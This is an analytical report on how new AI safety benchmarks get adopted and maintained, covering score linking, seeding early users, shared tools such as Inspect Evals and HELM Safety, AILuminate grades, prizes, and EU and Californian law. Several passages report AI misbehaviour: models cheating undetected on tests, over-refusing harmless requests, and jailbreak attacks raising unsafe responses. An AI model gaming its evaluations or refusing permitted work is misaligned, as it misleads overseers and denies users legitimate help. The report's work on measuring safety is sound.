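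Linking works badly when scores are close to 0% or 100%. If two models refuse 198 and 199 of the 200 requests in an old safety test, the formula puts them 0.7 units apart because of a single request. That is nearly as far apart as the models with scores of 50% and 73% in the table. The authors should therefore link the tests while the old one still separates models, or include older models that do badly on it. If they wait until the old test is saturated, they may have too few useful scores left.

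### Why safety may not fit on one scale

A single number works fairly well for capabilities because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Safety scores are less consistent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models across their eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

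HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure refusals of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. A new test of the same kind would probably be a good candidate for linking to either. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that only look harmful. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Putting all these tests on one scale would produce a number that rises as a model refuses more, with no clear relation to how safe the model is.

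Tests for agents can give even more conflicting results. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three such tests. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but it was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge. The tests measure different things, so neither is necessarily wrong, but nobody could predict one of these scores from the other.

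The same study shows why linking needs more than a handful of models. The correlation between these two scores was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. If two tests are unrelated, seven models will still produce a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction about a quarter of the time, while 18 models will do so about once in 30 attempts. A link based on fewer than about 20 models should therefore be provisional unless the agreement is very close.

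Two tests may also agree merely because they are scored the same way. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format ranked models similarly, and that format predicted agreement better than the concept the benchmarks were supposed to measure. If a new jailbreak test and HarmBench both use a language model as judge, some of their agreement may come from the judging. The new test's developers can check this by having people score a sample of the answers to both tests.

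A new test is easy to link to the incumbent if their rankings closely match, but it then adds little information and has to be harder, cheaper or more reliable to be worth adopting. A test that finds something the incumbent misses is more valuable, but old scores will predict its results poorly, so its developers have to rely on backfilling for all their comparisons.

Desai and colleagues have published every model's answers and scores, which makes a first attempt at linking a new test to existing benchmarks easier. A team could run its new test on 20 of those models and compare the results with dozens of existing benchmarks without rerunning those benchmarks. The team would need to find models that are still available in the same version, and add newer ones separately.

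### How large the first push should be

If the reporting threshold is the only obstacle, a few backfilled scores could be enough of a first push. A test that competes with a popular incumbent for space in papers may need many more early uses, and the growth models from earlier give a rough idea of how many.

Suppose the incumbent has 200 uses and the total number of uses in the field doubles every year. The incumbent's uses grow in proportion to the field's total to the power 0.6, and the newcomer's to the power 0.9 because it is better. (These are growth exponents, not values of fitness.) The incumbent therefore grows by about 52% a year and the newcomer by 87%. If seeding gives the newcomer s uses at the start, it catches up after y years, where

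s × 2^(0.9y) = 200 × 2^(0.6y), so y = log₂(200/s) / 0.3.

| Seeded uses | Years to catch up | Uses each test has by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.4 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 800 |

Doubling the seed always saves 3.3 years, but it takes ten extra uses to go from 10 to 20 and fifty to go from 50 to 100. Yet only the largest seed in the table produces a result within a benchmark's usual lifetime. Most of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 were less than three years old, so both tests would probably be obsolete in 11 years.

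The result depends heavily on how much better the new test is. If its exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.9, a seed of 20 takes 33 years to catch up. If the exponents are equal, the new test never catches up and stays at a tenth of the incumbent's uses. It may still be useful, because a tenth of a popular test's users is enough to provide plenty of scores for comparison.

Good timing can help a new test almost as much as a large seed. If saturation stops the old test from gaining uses, a new test with a seed of 20 catches up in 3.7 years, almost as fast as one with a seed of 100 when the old test is still growing. A team with limited money could therefore prepare the software and backfilled scores in advance, and save most of the promotion for when leading models approach the old test's limit.

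It is less clear what should count as a seeded use. Twenty backfilled scores in one report give the next user twenty comparisons, but they show only that the test's developers ran it themselves. Twenty papers by different teams also make readers and reviewers aware of the test. The table assumes that a seeded use attracts as many further uses as an ordinary one. If it is half as effective, a seed of 20 counts as 10, and the time in the table rises from 11 years to 14.

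### What experiments on early success found

The arithmetic assumes that early success leads to more success, and several experiments have tested this by giving some people early success at random. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues did this on the funding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org, according to Healy's *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014). Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success* reports that people given an early boost went on to have significantly more success than those who were not.

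Larger boosts, however, did not produce more later success. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that doubling initial funding, for example, did not double later success. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, concluded that the initial boost is what matters and that it most helps people who start with very little. A new safety test with no outside users also starts with very little.

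The evidence was weakest for petitions. The team added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions. These then attracted 2.32 further signatures on average, compared with 1.74 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. To get a clearer answer, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016).

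Not counting people who signed more than one petition, petitions that started with 5 signatures attracted 0.47 more on average, and those that started with 59 attracted 0.81 more. The trend was statistically significant but tiny, at about one extra signature for every 150 seeded. The content of the petition mattered at least as much. Asking for a millionaire tax instead of a higher capital gains tax had about the same effect as 60 more seeded signatures. This suggests that someone with a new test may gain more from improving it than from buying extra users.

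Seeding could have a larger effect on benchmarks than on petitions, because existing scores make a benchmark more useful to the next person who runs it, while existing signatures don't benefit the next person who signs a petition. Van de Rijt and colleagues also kept the number of signatures from affecting how prominently the site displayed a petition, whereas a benchmark with more users would normally become easier to find.

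If larger boosts bring diminishing returns, the table of seeds exaggerates both the benefit of going from 20 uses to 100 and the incumbent's advantage. When a test's attraction rises more slowly than its past use, two equally good tests gradually become equally popular, even if one starts far behind, so the newcomer needs less help at the start. A sponsor who can pay for 100 early uses might do better to give 20 each to five tests for different risks than to give them all to one.

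Early recognition can also keep the people behind a project working on it. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, researchers gave informal awards called "barnstars" to randomly chosen Wikipedia editors from the most productive 1%. The award raised median productivity by 60% compared with the control group. Of the 19 editors across both groups who stopped contributing, only five had received a barnstar from the researchers. Twelve recipients later got more barnstars from other people, compared with two editors in the control group. Li and colleagues interviewed a benchmark builder who had lost the incentive to improve his test because he never heard whether anyone used it. A first user who writes to a new test's builders may therefore also encourage them to keep improving it.

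### When the push favours a worse test

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false popularity information in an experiment with 12,207 participants on their Music Lab website. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

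The result is reassuring only about excellent tests. If two jailbreak tests are both fairly good, a push could decide which becomes standard, and later users might not correct the choice. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Promoting a poor safety test could likewise put some people off public tests altogether, although nobody has tried this with benchmarks.

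*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could recover even when only a small minority choose it. Many people follow the majority, but some choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives others a reason to choose it, until it takes the lead. This recovery requires enough people who can judge quality for themselves. A sponsor can make a safety test easier to judge by publishing its questions, scoring errors and known weaknesses along with its scores.

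### What a committed minority can do

Supporters of a new test sometimes hope that a small group of dedicated users can change what everyone else does. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members paired up at random, looked at a picture of a face and tried to choose the same name for it as their partner did. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise.

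Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added people who always used a new one. When these people made up less than 25% of the group, only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name at the end. When they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others in every group adopted it. In one case, adding a single committed person was enough to turn failure into success.

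The change can be sudden because people choose a name based on what their recent partners used. Someone who meets several committed people in a row may switch, which adds one more user of the new name. If the committed group is too small, people who switch soon meet enough users of the old name to switch back.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal. In their model, the necessary share rises when people remember more of their past encounters. Published scores stay available for years, so the share for benchmarks could be higher. A researcher can also report both an old test and a new one, losing only time, whereas two people naming a face cannot use both names at once. A new test can therefore survive more easily with few users, but the old one is also less likely to disappear suddenly.

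We therefore can't conclude that three of 11 developers, or a quarter of next year's jailbreak papers, would be enough to establish a new test. But the experiment does give a reason to concentrate the first users in one small community. Five committed teams are 25% of a group of 20 but 2.5% of a group of 200. If researchers working on prompt injection mostly read and review each other's papers, five early users among them will be more visible than five scattered across AI safety.

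### Recognising a failed push

The authors should decide beforehand how to judge whether the push has worked, because almost any promotion produces some activity. They also need to record which users they asked, helped or paid, so they can count the remaining users separately.

| Sign of failure | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| The only users are the authors, their collaborators and people they paid | The push bought uses but did not attract any |
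| Paid users leave the test out of their next paper | The results were not worth the work |
| Papers cite the test but report no scores | People know about it but find it unnecessary or hard to run |
| Different teams get different scores for the same model | The instructions or the judge leave too much room for variation |
| Only developers with good results report it | Readers cannot use the published scores to judge models in general |
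| Scores rise with capability alone | The test adds little to existing capability benchmarks |

A year without outside users is weak evidence about a test that had no push, but much stronger evidence about one that began with 20 seeded uses. With a growth exponent of 0.9, the seeded test should gain about 17 more uses in the first year, or about ten if the exponent is only 0.6. Even at 0.6, the chance of gaining none is about one in 4,000, so a year without outside users would be strong evidence that the seeded uses are not attracting others.

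The first year is less useful for telling a good test from a mediocre one. The better test could easily get 12 new uses by chance, or the weaker one 14. The authors should wait for a second year before deciding that a slow start reflects the test's quality, and they should ask people who tried the test why they stopped. If the problem is the code or the instructions, the authors can fix it and try again. If people say they learned nothing new from the results, more promotion won't help, and the authors should stop paying for uses.

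## Keeping a new test in use through shared tools, prizes and rules

After the first push to get a new test adopted, someone still has to repair its code, run it on new models and replace questions that have leaked or become too easy. Shared tools, industry groups, prizes and laws can help, but they change different parts of the earlier rule that a developer reports a test when v + c × n ≥ f. Shared software reduces the work included in f, and outside testers add to the n scores available for comparison. A grade that buyers ask for raises v, the value of the result on its own, and a law can add a penalty for reporting nothing.

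### Inspect Evals and the cost of upkeep

Inspect Evals is a free collection of tests that run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the institute created the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. A user who has installed the software can start a typical test with one command, so trying another test takes little work.

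The collection has mainly helped professional model testers. Arcadia Impact, which managed the collection in 2025, said its users included UK AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND, and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI. CAISI based its version of Cybench on the collection's version. Some testers run the tests only to check their set-up before an important exercise. This use makes a test better known, but if the scores stay private, the next developer can't compare its results with them.

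Nobody appears to have measured whether adding a test to the collection increases its published uses. Contributors added tests at different times, so researchers could compare each test's uses before and after it was added with those of tests that had not been added yet. They would have to allow for the chance that contributors chose tests that were already becoming popular.

Upkeep has been expensive. In autumn 2025, a UK AISI contract provided £53,000 for three months, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to maintain more than 90 tests. Arcadia Impact had asked for funding for three. Users complained of crashing tests, badly configured tools and undetected cheating by models, so some repeated the quality checks themselves, which took up some of the time a shared tool is meant to save. Individual grant-makers contributed $50,000 to fill the gap, and one of them wrote that a large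 funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

In May 2026, with more than 120 tests in the collection, the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new ones. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that updating one test could break another and that checking every submission thoroughly took too much work. Automated checks can still block a test that does not run or is insecure, according to the Inspect Evals user guide, but most quality checks now only inform users. A new safety test is therefore easier to list, but its authors have to keep it working themselves.

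### HELM Safety and the limits of supplying scores

HELM Safety is a Stanford University project that runs safety tests itself and publishes the scores. At launch, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 24 models on five tests, including HarmBench and BBQ. It cited a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that evaluations of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024.

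Being one of HELM Safety's five tests would help a new test much more than being one of Inspect's 120, because HELM Safety also provides scores. It backfills them on a large scale, and by the time Stanford HAI reviewed it in 2026, it had results for recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Yet these developers still rarely reported HarmBench or BBQ results themselves, as the mostly empty table of responsible-AI benchmarks showed.

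Making comparable scores available is therefore not enough to get developers to report a test. They may give outsiders' scores little weight, fear a bad result, or see no reason to repeat a test that Stanford has already run. The last reason would be harmless, since readers can get the scores from Stanford.

Stanford HAI's review lists the same five tests as the launch announcement. Most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98, so the suite did not separate the top models well. Even without a law, a shared tool can keep new tests out if nobody updates its list.

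### AILuminate's hidden prompts and public grades

MLCommons, an industry association best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, has set up a more formal system for keeping a test current. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. For each language, it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test.

MLCommons grades a system by comparing its rate of harmful responses with that of a reference system. A rate more than three times the reference rate is Poor, more than 1.5 times is Fair, between 0.5 and 1.5 times is Good, and less than 0.5 times is Very Good. Excellent requires a rate below 0.1%. If the reference rate is 2%, a system with a rate of 0.9% is Very Good, and its rate would have to fall more than ninefold for the system to be graded Excellent.

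This leaves room for improvement at the top, which should delay saturation, but it requires a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly marks one safe answer in 500 as harmful, a perfectly safe system will appear to give harmful answers 0.2% of the time and miss the top grade. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that language-model judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe.

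MLCommons selected systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first results because of public interest in them (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Sponsors of the project could choose whether to include their own systems. The largest developers therefore had less say over whether the public saw a grade, but a sponsor that expected a bad grade could stay out.

Leading developers show little sign of having adopted the AILuminate grades. Stanford HAI's 2026 review still shows models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Phi 4, both rated Very Good. The later Anthropic and OpenAI system cards described above do not include AILuminate among their outside tests.

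MLCommons' newer jailbreak benchmark covers only eight systems, all with downloadable weights. On average, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller systems, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. The known attacks in the benchmark may therefore already be too weak to show differences between the strongest models. Maple and colleagues also suspect that some models refuse because they recognise the form of a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless.

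In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It is meant to offer developers practice runs and official tests, and to give buyers a simple risk label. If large customers insisted on the label, v would rise for every developer that sells to them. But Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, so they have an interest in how strict the grades are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The same rules would suit MLCommons, because it would be grading some of its own funders.

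### What became of the SafeBench winners

A prize rewards the people who build a test but doesn't reduce what AI developers spend to use it. It can increase uptake only indirectly, by making more developers aware of the test or convinced that its results are meaningful.

The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, with $250,000 from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It attracted nearly 100 entries. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be, and how easy it was to run. Cybench, AgentDojo and BackdoorLLM won $50,000 each. Five others, including CVE-Bench and JailBreakV, won $20,000 each.

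Cybench became the most prominent winner in system cards, but Anthropic and the US and UK institutes were already using it when the prize was announced, so the prize cannot have caused those uses. CVE-Bench also won, yet it had no section in the Anthropic cards of November 2025 and February 2026. A fair way to estimate the prize's effect would be to compare the winners with the entries that narrowly missed, since these were probably of similar quality. The organisers would need to release the judges' rankings to make this possible.

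Prizes can also be slow. The Center for AI Safety opened the competition in March 2024 and planned to announce the winners in April 2025, 13 months later. Ten months after that, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench.

Education research suggests that the usual rate of dataset reuse can be low. In *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) examined 1,125 papers from three conferences and found 172 open datasets used in 204 publications. That is about 1.2 publications per dataset, so a prize-winning dataset with even a handful of later uses would stand out. But those uses could be wrongly credited to the prize if the judges picked datasets that researchers would have reused anyway. Datasets also disappear. When Švábenský and colleagues checked 13 web addresses for public datasets from a 2020 survey, four no longer worked.

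A sponsor could address both problems by paying part of the prize at the start and the rest a year or two later, if the test still runs and independent teams have used it. The second payment should not rise with each additional use, because that would give the winners a reason to pay teams to use the test.

### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require evaluations of the most advanced models, but neither names a test that developers must run.

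The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also test whether the models can be made to misbehave, and document the results. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply, evaluations should be rigorous and reproducible, and independent outsiders should normally carry out some of them. The Code mentions possible methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, but leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

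Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

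SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and take national and international standards into account. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

Under the Code, developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where needed, so they could run a new test many times without publishing any scores. SB 53 requires public summaries, but these help readers compare models only if developers happen to choose the same tests.

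It is too early to tell whether either law has increased the use of new tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, the leading European developer, last for safety, and called this a mismatch with the EU's leading role in regulation. But the ranking came out before the Commission could impose fines. The Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that offer models in the EU, so comparing companies by where they are based is a poor way to judge its effect.

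Governments also test models themselves. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A government tester can adopt a new test without waiting for a developer to use it first, and can also help create one. CAISI and other government experts advised Scale AI on building DualChem, a test of whether models assist with dangerous chemistry, according to Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026).

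| Route | Who pays | What it changes for the developer | Uptake so far | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software (Inspect Evals) | Government contract and grants, then test authors | Less work, so lower f | Widely used by testers, often in private | Nobody funds the repairs |
| Shared scoreboard (HELM Safety) | The university project that runs it | More scores to compare with, so higher n | Scores for dozens of models, but few reports by developers | The list of tests goes stale |
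| Industry group (AILuminate) | Sponsors and member companies | Higher v if buyers want the grade | Public grades, mostly for older models | Funders influence what they are graded on |
| Prize (SafeBench) | A philanthropic donor | Perhaps a little more v | One winner prominent in system cards, and already in use | The money stops when upkeep begins |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | Little, as the government runs the test | Five large US developers give early access | Results stay private |
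| Law | Developers | A penalty for not evaluating | No known effect on particular tests | Developers choose flattering tests |

### Naming a test or naming a standard

A law requiring a specific test would be the surest way to get it used. Suppose avoiding the penalty for leaving the test out is worth p to a developer, so that it reports if v + c × n + p ≥ f. The earlier developer that expected a bad score (v = 2, c = 1 and f = 10) did not report even after six rivals had. A penalty of 2 would make it report at that point, and a penalty of 8 would make it report even if no rival had.

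A legal requirement could keep a test in use after it has stopped being informative. Suppose a regulator had required Cybench in April 2025, when it won its prize, with a review after three years. The best models would have reached about 100% after ten months, and developers would have had to keep reporting their results for another 26 months. A yearly review would have reduced that to two months.

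Naming a test in the law would be even worse. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Benchmarks usually stay popular for far less than seven years. A legislature should therefore leave the list of tests to an agency that can change it without a new law.

If a rule sets a standard without naming specific tests, developers can switch to better tests whenever they like, but they can also publish only their most flattering results, as in the earlier example of the best three scores out of 20. Even if they don't cherry-pick, two developers might choose different tests, and readers couldn't compare their results.

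The harm from each problem depends on the risk being tested. Models improve so quickly at hacking that a required test could be useless within a year. Tests of bias or over-refusal may last longer, so naming one does less harm. For a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure well, a standard is the better choice, because naming a test would make an early and possibly poor definition official.

### Keeping a required test up to date

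Review dates work best if a test drops off the list automatically unless the regulator renews it, because an overworked agency will otherwise tend to leave old tests in place. AILuminate has a similar rule for its own versions. Developers must label results from a retired version as obsolete, and scientific papers may report new results from that version only alongside results from the latest one. Researchers who run the old version to compare their results with earlier scores therefore have to run the latest version too, so the old version's popularity leads to more use of the latest one.

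Hidden questions make it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but a company can record the questions when an outsider tests its commercial model over the internet. The test's owners could therefore replace a quarter of the hidden questions each year and keep the rest, so that new scores can still be compared with old ones. They should also publish the retired questions so that others can look for errors. FutureHouse was able to find the mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions.

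A rule could also reserve a place for a new test. For example, it could require developers to report results on three established tests and a fourth that is less than a year old, with the same new test for everyone. If the rule covered seven developers, the new test would have seven comparable scores in its first year, and no developer would have to adopt it before the others. At the end of the year, it would either replace the established test that separates models least or leave the list. Most of the benefit would disappear if each developer could choose its own new test.

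Choosing the new test would invite lobbying, so the regulator could draw it by lot from all the candidates that run reliably and pass basic quality checks. A lottery would also provide the missing evidence on whether early use makes a test popular. If the tests that won the draw later attracted many more voluntary users than equally good tests that lost, early use would be the likely cause.

When an independent group runs the tests, developers can't choose which scores to publish. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that covers 56 models and combines four public safety tests with one of the company's own. The index scores both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything cannot rank first. For now it leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

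The index's scores also depend on how the tests are run. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. The results reflect what a determined misuser could do with each kind of model, but they don't show which would be safer if both had the same filters. The company also uses its own versions of the four public tests, so the new scores may not match older ones.

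The security company Gray Swan goes further and writes the tests as well as running them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks with private questions. In its test of chemical-weapons safeguards, a single attack had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The test has scores for 54 models, so it is useful for comparison even if no developer adopts it. However, outsiders have to trust questions they cannot see.

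Testers must also make sure the model they tested is the one on sale. AILuminate's rules forbid companies to advertise a grade for a system whose safety features or hidden instructions have since changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical method, which can shorten a safety test to about ten questions, can also detect when a company has changed the model behind its service. A tester could therefore repeat a short version every month at little cost. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

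### A three-year budget for one test

The cost of all this for a single test depends mainly on staff. Arcadia Impact put the cost of about three full-time staff at £90,000 for three months, or £10,000 (about $13,500 at the exchange rate implied by its funding request) per person per month.

The budget below is for a test with about 1,000 questions and answers, half of them hidden. The monthly staff cost comes from Arcadia Impact, and the other inputs are assumptions:

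- Two people need six months to build the test, and experts charge $30,000 to check the questions and the automatic judge.
- Backfilling takes one person-month and covers 20 models at $100 each.
- Upkeep takes one person-month in the first year and two in each later year. The team also runs ten new models in the first year and 20 in each later year, at $100 each.
- In the second year, replacing a quarter of the hidden questions takes one person-month and $10,000 of expert time.
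- In the third year, a new version costs half as much to build and check as the original. Running both versions on the same 20 models adds $4,000.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $162,000 | – | – | $162,000 |
| Expert checks | $30,000 | – | – | $30,000 |
| Backfilling | $15,500 | – | – | $15,500 |
| Upkeep and new models | $14,500 | $29,000 | $29,000 | $72,500 |
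| Replacement | – | $23,500 | $100,000 | $123,500 |
| Total | $222,000 | $52,500 | $129,000 | $403,500 |

Almost half of the money goes on upkeep and replacement. A SafeBench first prize of $50,000 would cover about an eighth of the total, or less than three years of upkeep. If a funder pays only to build the test, it will probably stop working or become too easy within a few years.

The upkeep assumption is deliberately cautious. With three staff for 90 tests, Inspect Evals would have spent about $5,400 per test per year, a fifth of the staff cost assumed here for the later years. But that average includes many old and simple tests, and people who write new tests now have to maintain their own code.

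Staff account for 84% of the budget, so doubling the monthly cost would raise the total to $741,000. The price of running models matters little for a test of this kind, but it could matter a great deal for an agent test. If 40 tasks cost $10 per attempt and each model gets five attempts, backfilling 20 models would cost $40,000 instead of $2,000. A test built on unpublished software flaws would cost millions, according to the earlier estimate.

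### What to track and when to stop

The largest decision after launch is whether to pay $100,000 for a new version in the third year. The new version would cost $2,000 per outside use if it attracted 50 uses, but $20,000 per use if it attracted five, in which case the money would probably do more good elsewhere. The team should therefore collect the following figures during the second year. The thresholds are judgements, and the team should set its own before it sees the results.

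| Measure | How to count it | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Outside uses | Papers and system cards that report a score, excluding the authors, their collaborators and anyone they paid | Fewer than five in the second year |
| Repeat use | Outside users who report the test again in their next paper or model release | Fewer than one in four |
| Agreement | Differences between two teams' scores for the same model | More than five points for most models, even after repairs |
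| Separation | The gap between the best and fifth-best models, compared with its standard error | No clear gap in two checks six months apart |
| Effects on decisions | Releases delayed or safeguards changed because of a result | None in two years |

If scores disagree, the team should fix the test before spending more on publicity. If leading models all score near the maximum but many people still use the test, a harder version is worth making because it would start with an audience. If few people use the test even though it works well and still separates models, a new version is unlikely to help.

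A test with hardly any public uses can still be worth keeping if it changes what developers do, as SecureBio's screening test did. The team should ask known users about private results before it stops maintaining the test. If only one developer uses the test regularly, that developer can reasonably pay for the upkeep.

When the team stops, it should mark the test as retired, publish the hidden questions that are safe to release and leave the old scores online. Stopping after the second year would save $129,000, more than half the first-year cost of building another test.
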